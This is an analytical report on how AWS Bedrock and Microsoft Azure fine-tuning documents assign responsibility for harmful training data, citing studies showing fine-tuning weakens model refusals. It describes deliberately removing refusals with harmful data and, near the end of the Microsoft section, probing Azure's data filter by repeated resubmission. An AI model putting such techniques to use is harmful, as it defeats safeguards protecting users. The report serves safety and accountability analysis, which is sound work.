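# How cloud providers' fine-tuning documentation divides responsibility for harmful training data

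## Who takes part in hosted fine-tuning and what shared responsibility means

Fine-tuning, also called tuning or model customization, is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset. For example, a clinic might tune a general language model on its own letters so that the model writes in the clinic's style. A customer that lacks the hardware, or has no copy of the model it wants to change, can pay a provider to do the tuning. *DataShield* (2026), a paper on filtering tuning data, describes the usual arrangement. The customer uploads private data, the provider trains a model on it and keeps the result on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to the model over the internet.

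Companies that sell hosted fine-tuning publish documents on who must do what to keep it safe. Many use the "shared responsibility" model from cloud security, which divides duties between a provider and its customers. Harmful training data fits this framework awkwardly because cloud companies designed it to protect systems and the data in them, whereas a customer's dataset can make a safe AI model harmful to other people.

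### The three roles and the course of a job

The developer is the organisation that trained the base model. The host is the company whose service runs the tuning job and usually serves the resulting model. The tuning customer supplies the data and orders the job. One company can be both developer and host, as OpenAI was when it trained GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, and ran the service on which customers tuned it. The two roles can also belong to separate companies. For example, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers models that OpenAI developed, as Manral noted in *Generative AI* (2023), a proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as Meta did with Llama 2, customers can run the job on their own machines with no host involved.

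A fine-tuning job that researchers at the National Research Council Canada ran through OpenAI in 2025 shows the usual sequence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning affects a model's safety and includes part of the job's log. The researchers first needed an account. This is the earliest point at which a host can prevent harm, since the host decides whom to admit and whom to suspend. They then supplied a dataset of 14,624 question-and-answer pairs on everyday topics. A host can inspect such a file before training starts, and Fraser and colleagues describe OpenAI as screening uploads for explicitly harmful examples.

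The researchers chose a few settings and asked for five passes through the data. OpenAI did not disclose the training method. According to the log, training began at 14:03 and produced a new model at 14:45, which the customer could not yet use. OpenAI then logged "Evaluating model against our usage policies before enabling", and about thirteen minutes later it logged that the evaluation was complete and the model available. This post-training evaluation is the third point of control, where the host tests the model's answers and can withhold the model.

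The last check takes place while the model is in use. The researchers sent their tuned models hundreds of unsafe requests to see how many the models would fulfil. Partway through, OpenAI emailed them that it had flagged their account for generating text for political campaigning, which its terms forbid. They traced the warning to ten test questions about promoting political beliefs, dropped those questions and carried on. This kind of monitoring covers prompts and answers, so it can catch harm that the earlier checks missed, but only after someone has started using the model.

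### Why the dataset matters

In a typical tuning file, each example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights θ by an amount Δθ to make the wanted answers as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ) over all examples. The sum includes only the customer's examples, so unless some of them show the model declining a request, nothing in the formula would preserve its tendency to decline.

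Developers put much work into training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, using examples of good conduct and human ratings of its answers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing protective methods, points to a weakness in hosted fine-tuning. Developers do the expensive safety training once, before the customer's lighter tuning, and nobody repeats it afterward. The provider therefore assumes that the tuned model will still refuse harmful requests.

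Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on public datasets with no harmful purpose. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.6% to 12.1%.

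These customers would have meant no harm. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students, trusts the developer's safety training and takes no precautions of its own. If the tuning weakens the model's refusals without the firm noticing, the students end up using the weakened model. Someone who wants a model without refusals can also weaken them deliberately with harmful training data, which usually does more damage.

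The models in that experiment are now old, and later work has found less uniform results. Fraser and colleagues tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The share rose in every case, but it varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, in the most extreme case from 0.73 to 0.82. When the researchers replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, most of the increase disappeared. This suggests that unfamiliar material weakens refusals more than the mechanics of training do.

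A year later the same institute reported mixed results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on school mathematics, the share of harmful answers from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 9.4% to 11.2%, while the share from a Qwen model fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers less often than the original on one set of test questions and more often on another. Some harmful ratings were spurious, because models tuned to reply with a single letter did the same for unsafe questions, and the automatic judge often marked those meaningless replies as harmful.

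Other recent results also vary. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a proposal for safer tuning, reports that Llama-3.1-8B lost substantial safety after training on the same mathematics problems, though less than it lost after training on harmful data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that model's safety roughly unchanged. Among the medically tuned models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were safer than their base versions, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing tuned models, also reports safety changes that vary substantially with the model and the subject of the data. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and Fraser and colleagues say the effect on larger ones is an open question.

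The part of the 2023 finding that still holds is a risk that no one can rule out by reading the dataset. A collection of school mathematics contains nothing for a content filter to catch, so if training on it weakens a model, only testing the trained model or monitoring it in use will reveal the loss. Filtering the dataset is still useful for stopping the harmful examples that do the greater damage. But Qi and colleagues observe that it requires the host to inspect its customers' data, which raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. A statement that a host "checks" fine-tuning is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the host checks the data or the model, and for what.

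### Where shared responsibility comes from

A company that runs its own servers handles all of their security, from door locks to passwords. When it rents servers, the provider takes over part of that work. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a page from Amazon's cloud division (copy of 28 July 2026), makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and networks, and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what it puts there and how it configures it.

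The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the kind of service. On Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines (infrastructure as a service), the customer installs the operating system's security updates, maintains its own applications and configures the firewall. With more finished services, such as Amazon's S3 storage and DynamoDB database, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform. The customer remains responsible for its data, including encryption choices, classification and permissions. Some duties apply to both companies, such as training their own staff. In an undated post on its early papers about Azure (copy of 31 August 2026), Microsoft described "a spectrum of responsibilities" across infrastructure, platform and software as a service. With software as a service, the customer rents a finished application, such as email, and the provider operates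 nearly all of it.

Both companies make the customer responsible for its data, however they divide the other responsibilities. This is a sensible default in cloud security, because the customer knows what its files contain and who should see them. In that context, the responsibility covers protecting data from loss, theft and unauthorized access, but not judging whether its content could harm other people.

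Manral, the founder of the security firm Precize, applied the three service types to generative AI in July 2023. In his infrastructure case, the customer trains a model on data it chooses, runs the model itself, and must validate the data's origin and security. In his platform case, the provider supplies and runs a trained model and is responsible for the security of its training data. In his software case, the provider is fully responsible for the model. Hosted fine-tuning combines the first two cases, because the customer supplies the data, as with infrastructure, but the provider does the training and serves the resulting model, as with a platform. Manral's division does not settle who should check the data in this mixed case, and he asks for validation of origin and security without mentioning harmful content. Amazon has since applied the shared-responsibility model to Bedrock, its service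 for AI models, and Microsoft has published a layered version for AI.

Such documents can use the same words for two different aims. Protection of the customer means preventing harm to the customer who tunes the model, such as a stranger reading its training file or adding poisoned examples to it. Protection from the customer means preventing harm that the customer might do to other people, knowingly or not. Encryption serves only the first aim, while searching the file for instructions on committing crimes mainly serves the second. A post-training evaluation can serve both, because it would warn the well-meaning maker of the school tutor and would also stop someone who had removed the refusals on purpose. The sentence "the customer is responsible for its training data" could refer to either aim. It could be a security rule that the customer must guard the file, or a safety rule that the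 customer must check for harm that it might itself be causing.

### From responsibility to public accountability

Assigning someone a duty does not by itself make them accountable for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only expose a failing still counts if others can act on the exposure. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from simply providing information.

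Openness is therefore not enough for accountability as Bovens defines it. A company that publishes a detailed table of duties informs its readers, but the table alone doesn't entitle anyone to question the company or ensure consequences if it neglects its duties. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders struggle to work out who did what and whom to hold accountable. He had officials and public bodies in mind, whereas fine-tuning divides the contributions among up to three organisations, and contracts largely set the terms between them.

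A contract creates some accountability, since a host can question its customer and close the account, as OpenAI's warning to the Canadian researchers implied. Public accountability also requires a forum that includes people outside the contract. These could be regulators, courts, journalists or independent researchers, provided that the company owes them an explanation and their judgement can have consequences for it. Protection from the customer is meant for the students who use the badly tuned tutor, and they have signed nothing with the host or the developer.

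Four questions bring this down to the level of a single document:

- Whom does the company name as responsible for the content of the training data?
- Does it state that anyone checks that content, and for what? A search for malformed records or personal data is not a search for harmful instructions.
- What follows when a dataset fails the check? The host might reject the file, stop the job or suspend the account, or it might only warn.
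- Could an outsider tell whether the responsible party had done its duty, for example from published test results or an independent audit?

The last question draws most directly on Bovens, but a good answer meets only part of his definition of accountability. An outsider who can see that a host neglected a check still needs a way to demand an explanation.

Published documents can support only limited answers, because companies do not describe every safeguard they run. Tuning had raised the share of unsafe requests that the open models fulfilled. In the Canadian experiment with GPT-4o-mini, however, the models tuned through OpenAI's service were safer on average than the original, though the measurements varied widely. Fraser and colleagues inferred that OpenAI was applying further safeguards during or after tuning, but they could not see what these were. They describe OpenAI as checking the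 dataset, yet the log they printed begins with the start of training and has no entry for such a check. A check may therefore exist even if a document does not mention it, but the company has made no public statement there that anyone could hold it to.

Hosts also revise their web pages, often without marking what changed, and a duty they accept in one version may be missing from the next. A quotation is evidence only of the wording on the day someone copied it, so each quotation needs that date.

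## Amazon Bedrock: the customer answers for the data and the host may detect abuse

AWS offers AI models through Amazon Bedrock, including its own and those of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers can fine-tune some of these models, and the developer, customer and host are then often three different companies. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* announced one such option. Anthropic developed the model, the customer supplies a file of 32 to 10,000 examples, and AWS trains a copy of the model that only this customer can use.

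AWS runs each model developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to its help page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* (copy of April 2026). Under the AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026, developers also cannot access a customized model. Anthropic therefore has no direct way to inspect a tuned Claude 3 Haiku or the dataset used to tune it, so AWS is the only party other than the customer that could check the data.

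AWS is technically able to check a dataset for harmful content, because its software must read the data to train on it. The file is in the customer's own storage on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Model customization access and security* (copy of April 2026) instructs the customer to give Bedrock permission to open the file and, if necessary, decrypt it. The important question is whether AWS commits to looking for harmful content in the file.

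### Two versions of the abuse-detection page

Such a commitment would most naturally appear in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page of the Bedrock user guide. Two copies of the page differ on almost every point. One is from the main AWS site and dates from 3 June 2026. The other dates from 17 October 2026 and is from the guide AWS publishes for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for customers in Europe.

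| Subject | Main site, 3 June 2026 | European Sovereign Cloud, 17 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | Must keep uploads free of illegal images | Is responsible for all data input and all generated content |
| Automated detection | AWS "implements" it and may run classifiers on any model, possibly including fine-tuned ones | AWS "may use" it |
| Human review | None | Possible for two Claude models and for apparent child sexual abuse material |
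| Storage of prompts and answers | None | Up to 30 days for named models |
| Sharing with developers | AWS may share classifier metrics | AWS does not share the prompts and answers it retains |
| Apparent child sexual abuse material | AWS "may use" detection and "will block" the request | AWS "uses" detection and "may block" the request |
| Failed fine-tuning jobs | Customer may have to pay for them | No mention |
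| Suspension | AWS may suspend access to Bedrock | AWS may suspend access to one model or to Bedrock |

The June text mentions fine-tuning twice, first in a passage about classifiers, programs that sort prompts and answers by type of harm. AWS wrote that it "may" run them on its own and other companies' models, and that this "may include" models tuned on Bedrock. Neither statement commits AWS to anything, so it could have left every tuned model unmonitored without contradicting its page. Even a firm promise to run the classifiers would not have covered the training file, because they examine a model in use.

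The second reference is more revealing. AWS warned customers that it might bill them for failed fine-tuning jobs if "our automated tests" found model responses inconsistent with the developer's licence terms and policies. These tests check responses, so they are a form of post-training evaluation. AWS did not state how many questions it asks a tuned model, what score counts as a failure, or whether it tests every job. The warning also covers only other developers' models, not Amazon's own. And responses can breach a licence without being harmful, since a licence can restrict uses that endanger nobody.

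In the October text, the customer's responsibility has moved to the first sentence and become broader. Customers were responsible in the June text for keeping illegal images out of their uploads, and are now responsible for "data input into, and content generated using" Bedrock. "Data input" could mean only prompts, or also training files. "Content generated" would cover whatever a tuned model produces either way. Because the sentence introduces a page about misuse, it reads more naturally as a duty not to cause harm than as a duty to guard data.

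### Whether AWS dropped its tests of tuned models

The two copies come from different sites, and AWS warns at the top of the European one that services may vary by region, so they don't establish that AWS tested tuned models in June and had stopped by October. The history of the main page is relevant to that question.

In a copy from August 2024, AWS described running classifiers on Titan, an earlier family of Amazon models, and on models from other companies. That copy lacks the sentence extending this to fine-tuned models, so AWS added it later. AWS revised the main page in early June 2026. The copy of 3 June has no sentence about keeping flagged OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days, but a reader quoted one from the page in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, an online discussion of 10 June. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates a related change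 in the AWS Service Terms to 2 June.

The main page has since taken on the same general structure as the European one. AWS's *Data retention*, a page on the main site (copy of 23 November 2026), directs readers to a section called "Model-specific abuse detection", a heading that appears in the European text but not in the June text. AWS was still displaying the European text unchanged on 4 November. AWS may well have cut the two fine-tuning references from the main page in the same revision, but this evidence does not prove it.

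Even if the cut is confirmed, AWS may still be running the tests. On 2 August 2026 the European guide still contained AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, which lists an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as "including materials" potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS advises the customer to make sure the training dataset contains nothing contrary to Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the problem persists.

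This message is the closest AWS's Bedrock documentation comes to describing training-data screening. AWS may scan the file itself, as the word "materials" suggests, or it may run the response tests described in June and, when a model fails them, tell the customer to look for the cause in the data. Only response tests could reveal the damage that harmless data sometimes does. But a scan might find a few harmful examples on an obscure subject, which response tests could miss if they didn't cover that subject.

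The message names only Anthropic. AWS lists no equivalent message for models from Meta or other developers, or for its own models. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers permissions, regions, file formats and image sizes. It doesn't describe any check for harmful content, but it refers customers with failed jobs to the troubleshooting page.

AWS does not specify which content will stop a job, but it is much more definite about formatting. The troubleshooting page gives an example in which a record of 4,097 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) exceeds a limit of 4,096. AWS's *Preparing data for fine-tuning Understanding models* (copy of June 2025), which covers Amazon's Nova models, states that a job "will fail" if a prompt begins with one of several reserved speaker labels.

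Amazon both develops and hosts Nova, so the tests are not backed by another company's licence. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models, Amazon describes a different safeguard. It says it trains models to be "resilient to malicious customer fine-tuning efforts". This would reduce the damage from a harmful dataset without anyone having to read it, but the framework includes no measurement of the reduction. The "rigorous data review process" it describes applies to Amazon's own training stages, not to customers' files.

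Another Nova control applies after training. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that customers with an approved business need could adjust moderation for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Amazon keeps some controls fixed for all customers, including those that protect children. It has published no similar distinction between adjustable and fixed limits for the contents of a tuning file.

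### The detailed rules for models in use

AWS can be precise about safety duties when it chooses to be. The October text begins from "zero operator access", a design in which the provider's own staff cannot read what customers send to a model or receive from it. AWS then sets out the exceptions:

- For OpenAI's models, apart from four in the gpt-oss family, AWS keeps the traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. Eligible customers may ask for an exemption.
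- For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag.
- When AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in images, it may store and review them to decide whether they are such material. It may also report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation, or to another authority.

Under one of the exemptions, customers in AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program can use the Claude models without any retention until 31 December 2026. The 30-day rule applies to them after that.

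The data-retention page on the main site also says that Bedrock returns an error for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 until customers switch on a setting that permits AWS to review their traffic. The page is broader than the European text on one point, because AWS reserves the right to review data from any request to these models, whether or not a classifier has flagged it.

The developer, Anthropic, prompted this arrangement. When Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, AWS said in its news blog that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. According to AWS's documentation at the time, customers of Fable 5 and another new model, Claude Mythos 5, had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS withdrew both models on 12 June at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export-control directive. By November AWS was offering Fable 5 again under different terms.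 It had taken over the review from Anthropic and said that it no longer shared customers' content with any developer.

AWS has nothing as precise for training data. It says its retention settings cover prompts and outputs from "inference requests", which are requests to a finished model. It also says that nothing has changed for Claude models released before Fable 5. These include Claude 3 Haiku, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed as the Claude model open to fine-tuning on Bedrock. The new rules on human review would therefore not cover a customer who deliberately removed that model's refusals, either while training the model or while using it.

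Zero operator access does not explain the gap, because it limits only what people at AWS may read. It would be a reason not to have staff look through customers' datasets, but it does not prevent software from scanning them, just as it does not prevent classifiers from examining prompts. A statement as exact as the one for Claude Fable 5 would specify which tunable models' datasets AWS scans, what it scans for, how long it keeps flagged examples and who may read them.

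### What AWS tells tuning customers to guard against

AWS gives its fullest advice on tuning data in a security guide, *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, which identifies three risks. Someone might steal the training data, someone might poison it by inserting malicious prompts or malware, and attackers might manipulate the model through prompts or extract data from it once it is in use. The remedies include encryption, narrow access permissions and private networks.

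These measures all protect the customer. In AWS's account of poisoning, the attacker tampers with the customer's file. A customer who wrote the harmful examples would pass every test, because the file would be encrypted, have the correct permissions and contain exactly what its owner intended. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* similarly describes how GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, can detect that someone has changed the storage location from which a training job takes its data. GuardDuty would alert a clinic to an intruder who had substituted another dataset, but it would not assess the contents of either dataset.

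The customization guide hints at a content check in one place, where AWS recommends alerts for "jailbreak prompts or sensitive information in training files". Searching for jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, would find some harmful data. However, the only tool the guide describes for examining datasets is Macie, which identifies sensitive data such as personal details. The guide also refers readers to earlier chapters for Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, but doesn't explain what Comprehend should look for in a training file. The customer would have to set up any of these tools, so they offer little protection against a customer who intends harm.

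AWS ties this guidance to Scope 4 of its *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts uses of AI into five levels according to how much of the model and data the customer owns. The levels range from an employee using a public chatbot (Scope 1) to an organisation training a model from scratch (Scope 5). Scope 4 covers fine-tuning another company's model, and AWS's example is a hospital system that summarises patient records in the style doctors expect.

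For Scope 4, AWS advises customers to keep personal data out of training and to give the tuned model the same confidentiality level as the most sensitive data used to train it, because they cannot block particular users from parts of what the model has learned. If a person later asks to have their data deleted, the only fully effective method is to remove it from the dataset and retrain the model. This advice is useful for the hospital, but it covers only confidentiality and privacy.

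The matrix briefly addresses wider harm. AWS tells customers in Scopes 3 to 5 to consider "both AI safety and data security risks" when they assess what could go wrong. Its main example is prompt injection, where an attacker's text manipulates a model. It recommends Bedrock Guardrails, a configurable set of filters, as additional protection. AWS also tells Scope 4 customers to check its legal terms and the model developer's. This is the closest the matrix comes to addressing whether the training data is acceptable, and customers have to find the answer in those terms.

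### Responsibility, sanctions and outside scrutiny

Under the AWS Service Terms of May 2026, the customer is responsible for ensuring that its use of any AI service complies with the law and the AWS Responsible AI Policy. That policy prohibits uses such as deliberate disinformation, harassment and the abuse of minors, for other developers' models as well as AWS's own. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* adds each developer's terms. These rules cover datasets without singling them out, because training a model is a use of the service.

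A clause on intellectual property, which covers copyright and similar claims, also makes customers responsible for how they change a model. AWS promises to defend customers if someone claims that the output of certain Amazon models infringes their rights, but the promise does not apply if the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning.

AWS's commitments on checking are weaker. The Service Terms provide that Bedrock "may use" automated mechanisms to detect harmful content. *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, an AWS blog post by a specialist in AI abuse, uses the phrase "might implement". The Service Terms' fine-tuning clause gives the customer exclusive use of the tuned model and restricts AWS's access to it, but does not mention screening. AWS has thus published no promise to scan a dataset or to test every tuned model. The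 error message about Anthropic's terms is still good evidence that AWS runs some tests, since a company has little reason to document a message that its systems never produce.

If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or the agreement, it "will notify" the customer. It may then ask the customer to remove the content, and after two business days it may remove the content itself or suspend the service. It can remove illegal content without warning. A training file stored with AWS would presumably count as customer content. But AWS has to notify the customer only once it has formed that belief, and the clause doesn't require it to look for violations.

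According to the blog post, a customer that receives a report of abuse involving a model in use should acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, correct the problem and tell AWS what it found. AWS supplies a small sample of identifiers for the suspect prompts. If the customer believes it did nothing wrong, it should explain why. In Bovens's terms, AWS is the forum here, but only for its own customer. Someone harmed by a tuned model gets no comparable right to ask AWS why its tests missed the problem.

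Outsiders have little information about this testing. AWS does not say on these pages how many jobs it tests or how many fail. In its safety framework, Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation of its frontier models when it launches them, but this does not cover versions that customers make. When the Future of Life Institute assessed Claude 3 Haiku's fine-tuning in November 2025, it wrote "Safety mitigations are in place" and cited AWS.

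The Service Terms allow customers to test AWS's services and publish the results, provided that they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and accept that AWS may test their products in return. A researcher could therefore tune a model on harmless data, measure how its refusals changed and report the findings. To find out whether AWS catches harmful data, the researcher would have to upload some. The clause contains no exemption from the rules on prohibited content, so AWS could treat the researcher like any other customer who broke those rules.

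## Microsoft: fine-tuning assigned to the customer, data checked by the host

Microsoft makes a clearer commitment than AWS about training data. For OpenAI models on Azure, its published procedure is to examine the customer's dataset before training and test the tuned model afterward. Neither of Microsoft's two documents on shared responsibility for AI describes this procedure, and one lists fine-tuning among the things customers "own". A customer who read only those documents would expect less checking than Microsoft carries out, at least for some models.

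Microsoft sells these services through Microsoft Foundry, a platform previously called Azure AI Studio and Azure AI Foundry. It offers OpenAI's models there under the name Azure OpenAI.

### Who is responsible for tuning

Microsoft's page on shared responsibility for AI (copy of June 2026) divides the work into three layers. The platform layer contains the training data, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the weights and other settings that determine the model's behaviour. The application layer is the software people use to reach the model, such as the chat window of a school tutor. The usage layer covers what people do with the model, for which Microsoft recommends acceptable-use policies and user training.

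Microsoft writes that security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". In hosted fine-tuning, the customer chooses the examples and Microsoft runs the training, so this rule doesn't settle who should look for harmful examples. The platform layer includes training data, but Microsoft treats safeguarding it as a security matter and does not distinguish the developer's data from the customer's. The duties concerning harmful content involve safety systems that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft says it has built such a system into Azure OpenAI, but this kind of filter works on a model in use and would not examine a training file.

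Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to leave "custom model building" to those with deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. It does not specify whether fine-tuning counts as custom model building. This is only a recommendation, so it would not prevent an inexperienced customer from starting a fine-tuning job.

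Microsoft addresses tuning in two places in its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a compliance page (copy of March 2026). In the part on its own responsibilities, it says that for platform services such as Azure AI it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration". In the part on customers', it says that customers of infrastructure and platform services "own the design and implementation of AI models and applications", including fine-tuning.

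The statement about sharing is the stronger commitment, because it prevents Microsoft from disclaiming all responsibility for tuning. But Microsoft attaches no specific task to it, and in the next sentence promises only to operate and secure the underlying platform. Microsoft could claim to have done its share by protecting the training machines, without looking at a dataset. The statement about ownership doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. It also doesn't define "own", which could mean deciding how to tune a model, doing the work or answering for the result.

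The two statements are compatible if the customer decides what to train on and Microsoft provides a safe place to do it. Judging the examples would then probably be the customer's job. But the data duties Microsoft lists for customers are to classify their data, protect it and manage it from creation to deletion. The maker of the school tutor could do all of this and still release a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Microsoft also gives customers a broader instruction to take "proactive steps to mitigate misuse", which might cover harmful training data, but it doesn't mention such data there.

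In its transparency note for Azure OpenAI (copy of April 2026), Microsoft warns that a model can inherit harmful content, such as stereotypes, from its tuning data, and says that customers "should carefully select and pre-process their data". The wording is firmer for personal information, which customers "are responsible for" removing, so Microsoft requires them to deal with private examples but only recommends that they deal with harmful ones. Microsoft also says it has added its own evaluation steps to detect harmful content in the training and outputs of tuned models.

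### How Microsoft checks the dataset and the model

Microsoft announced these evaluations in May 2024, when it released GPT-4 fine-tuning in public preview. AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for them in a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. Customers worried that they might accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to prevent "bad actors" from deliberately adapting powerful models.

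Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (copy from 2025) describes the procedure. A job goes through these steps:

1. Before training, Microsoft's software examines the dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm.
2. If it detects harmful content above a specified severity level, the job fails. A message names the categories and asks the customer to fix the data and try again.
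3. If the dataset passes, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates conversations with it, looking for the same four kinds of harm in its answers.
4. If the model produces harmful content at more than "an acceptable rate", the customer cannot deploy it. A message again names the categories, and suggests reviewing the dataset and resubmitting the job.

The data check fully qualifies as training-data screening because it looks for content that could harm other people and can stop the fine-tuning job. The model test is a post-training evaluation, so it could also detect when harmless data has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

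Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them. The filters a customer configures for a deployed model do not affect them. Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource. It does not store the training data for this purpose and keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This partly answers the privacy objection that Qi and colleagues raised to inspecting customers' data. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail either evaluation, whereas AWS warned in June 2026 that it might bill customers for failed jobs.

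The threshold for data concerns how severe the content is, while the one for the model concerns how often harmful answers occur. Microsoft doesn't state whether one severe example in the data is enough to stop a job. For the safety evaluators it offers to customers, Microsoft (June 2026) calculates a "defect rate", the percentage of responses in which it detects undesired content. If the tuning test works the same way, Microsoft would block the model when the percentage of harmful answers in a category exceeded some limit.

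Microsoft has published neither *n* nor *t*, and both affect what a pass means. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of all possible test questions. In a random sample of 100 questions, it would score below 3% or above 7% about a quarter of the time. A model close to the limit could therefore fail, then pass on a second attempt without becoming any safer.

A fixed limit also doesn't show whether tuning has made a model worse. If the limit were 5%, a model whose rate had risen from 1% to 4% would pass, and its maker would learn only that it could be deployed. The tutoring firm would need scores from before and after training to see that its model now refused fewer harmful requests. Microsoft advises customers to evaluate their tuned models and monitor the outputs, so the firm could measure the change itself.

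The simulated conversations may resemble those in Microsoft's customer-facing safety evaluations, which its documentation describes (copy of April 2026). In those evaluations, a GPT-4o model tuned for the purpose sends adversarial prompts to the customer's application, and another GPT-4o model labels the content risk from very low to high. Microsoft says that it tests tuned models with Azure's "built-in risk and safety metrics", but doesn't say whether it uses the same two-model method.

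A customer who deliberately submits harmful data faces mild consequences if it fails the check. Microsoft invites the customer to correct the data and resubmit, and mentions no limit on attempts, no human review and no suspension. Someone trying to remove a model's refusals could delete the examples most likely to have triggered the filter and try again, learning a little about the filter's limits each time.

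Microsoft monitors for abuse separately. Microsoft (copy of July 2025) describes using classifiers on prompts and answers to look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its Code of Conduct. These classifiers would cover a tuned model's behaviour in use, not a series of rejected datasets. Microsoft (copy of May 2026) lets "managed customers" apply for changes to this monitoring but offers no such option for the tuning thresholds.

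### What the checks reject and what they may miss

Two complaints on Microsoft's support forum show how a rejection can affect a customer. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes trying to fine-tune GPT-4o on data that included film and television segments. Microsoft's responsible AI ("RAI") check rejected the dataset for violence. Cohen ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, removed every conversation containing a flagged message, and received the same error. Cohen complained about the wasted time and said that Azure had not identified the offending rows.

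The two filters may have disagreed because Microsoft's was set to reject milder content, so the disagreement doesn't show which was right. The script that Cohen posted removes only messages that OpenAI's tool flags outright. It defines a far stricter score limit but never applies it.

Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation tuning a text classifier. Its validation file, a set of examples for measuring progress during training, failed with the message "violence (70)", which probably refers to 70 flagged lines. Ayala said the classifier needed these examples. Microsoft had already given the organisation permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, and Ayala asked whether this permission could extend to tuning.

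This case shows a difficulty with judging training data by its content. A training example for a classifier might contain a violent passage in the user's message *u* and the single word "violent" in the wanted answer *a*. Training on it makes that answer more probable but does not teach the model to write the passage. A filter that scores the whole example could still reject it. Microsoft does not say whether it evaluates messages and answers separately.

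The two complaints don't show how often the check is wrong, because customers whose data passed had no reason to post, and others whose data failed may have agreed with the verdict. They show that strict screening can delay legitimate customers even when Microsoft waives the fee. Microsoft has since provided some help with diagnosis. In June 2026, SkillsMP, a directory of instruction files for AI assistants, carried a Microsoft file with a script for investigating the error "User data has failed data safety check".

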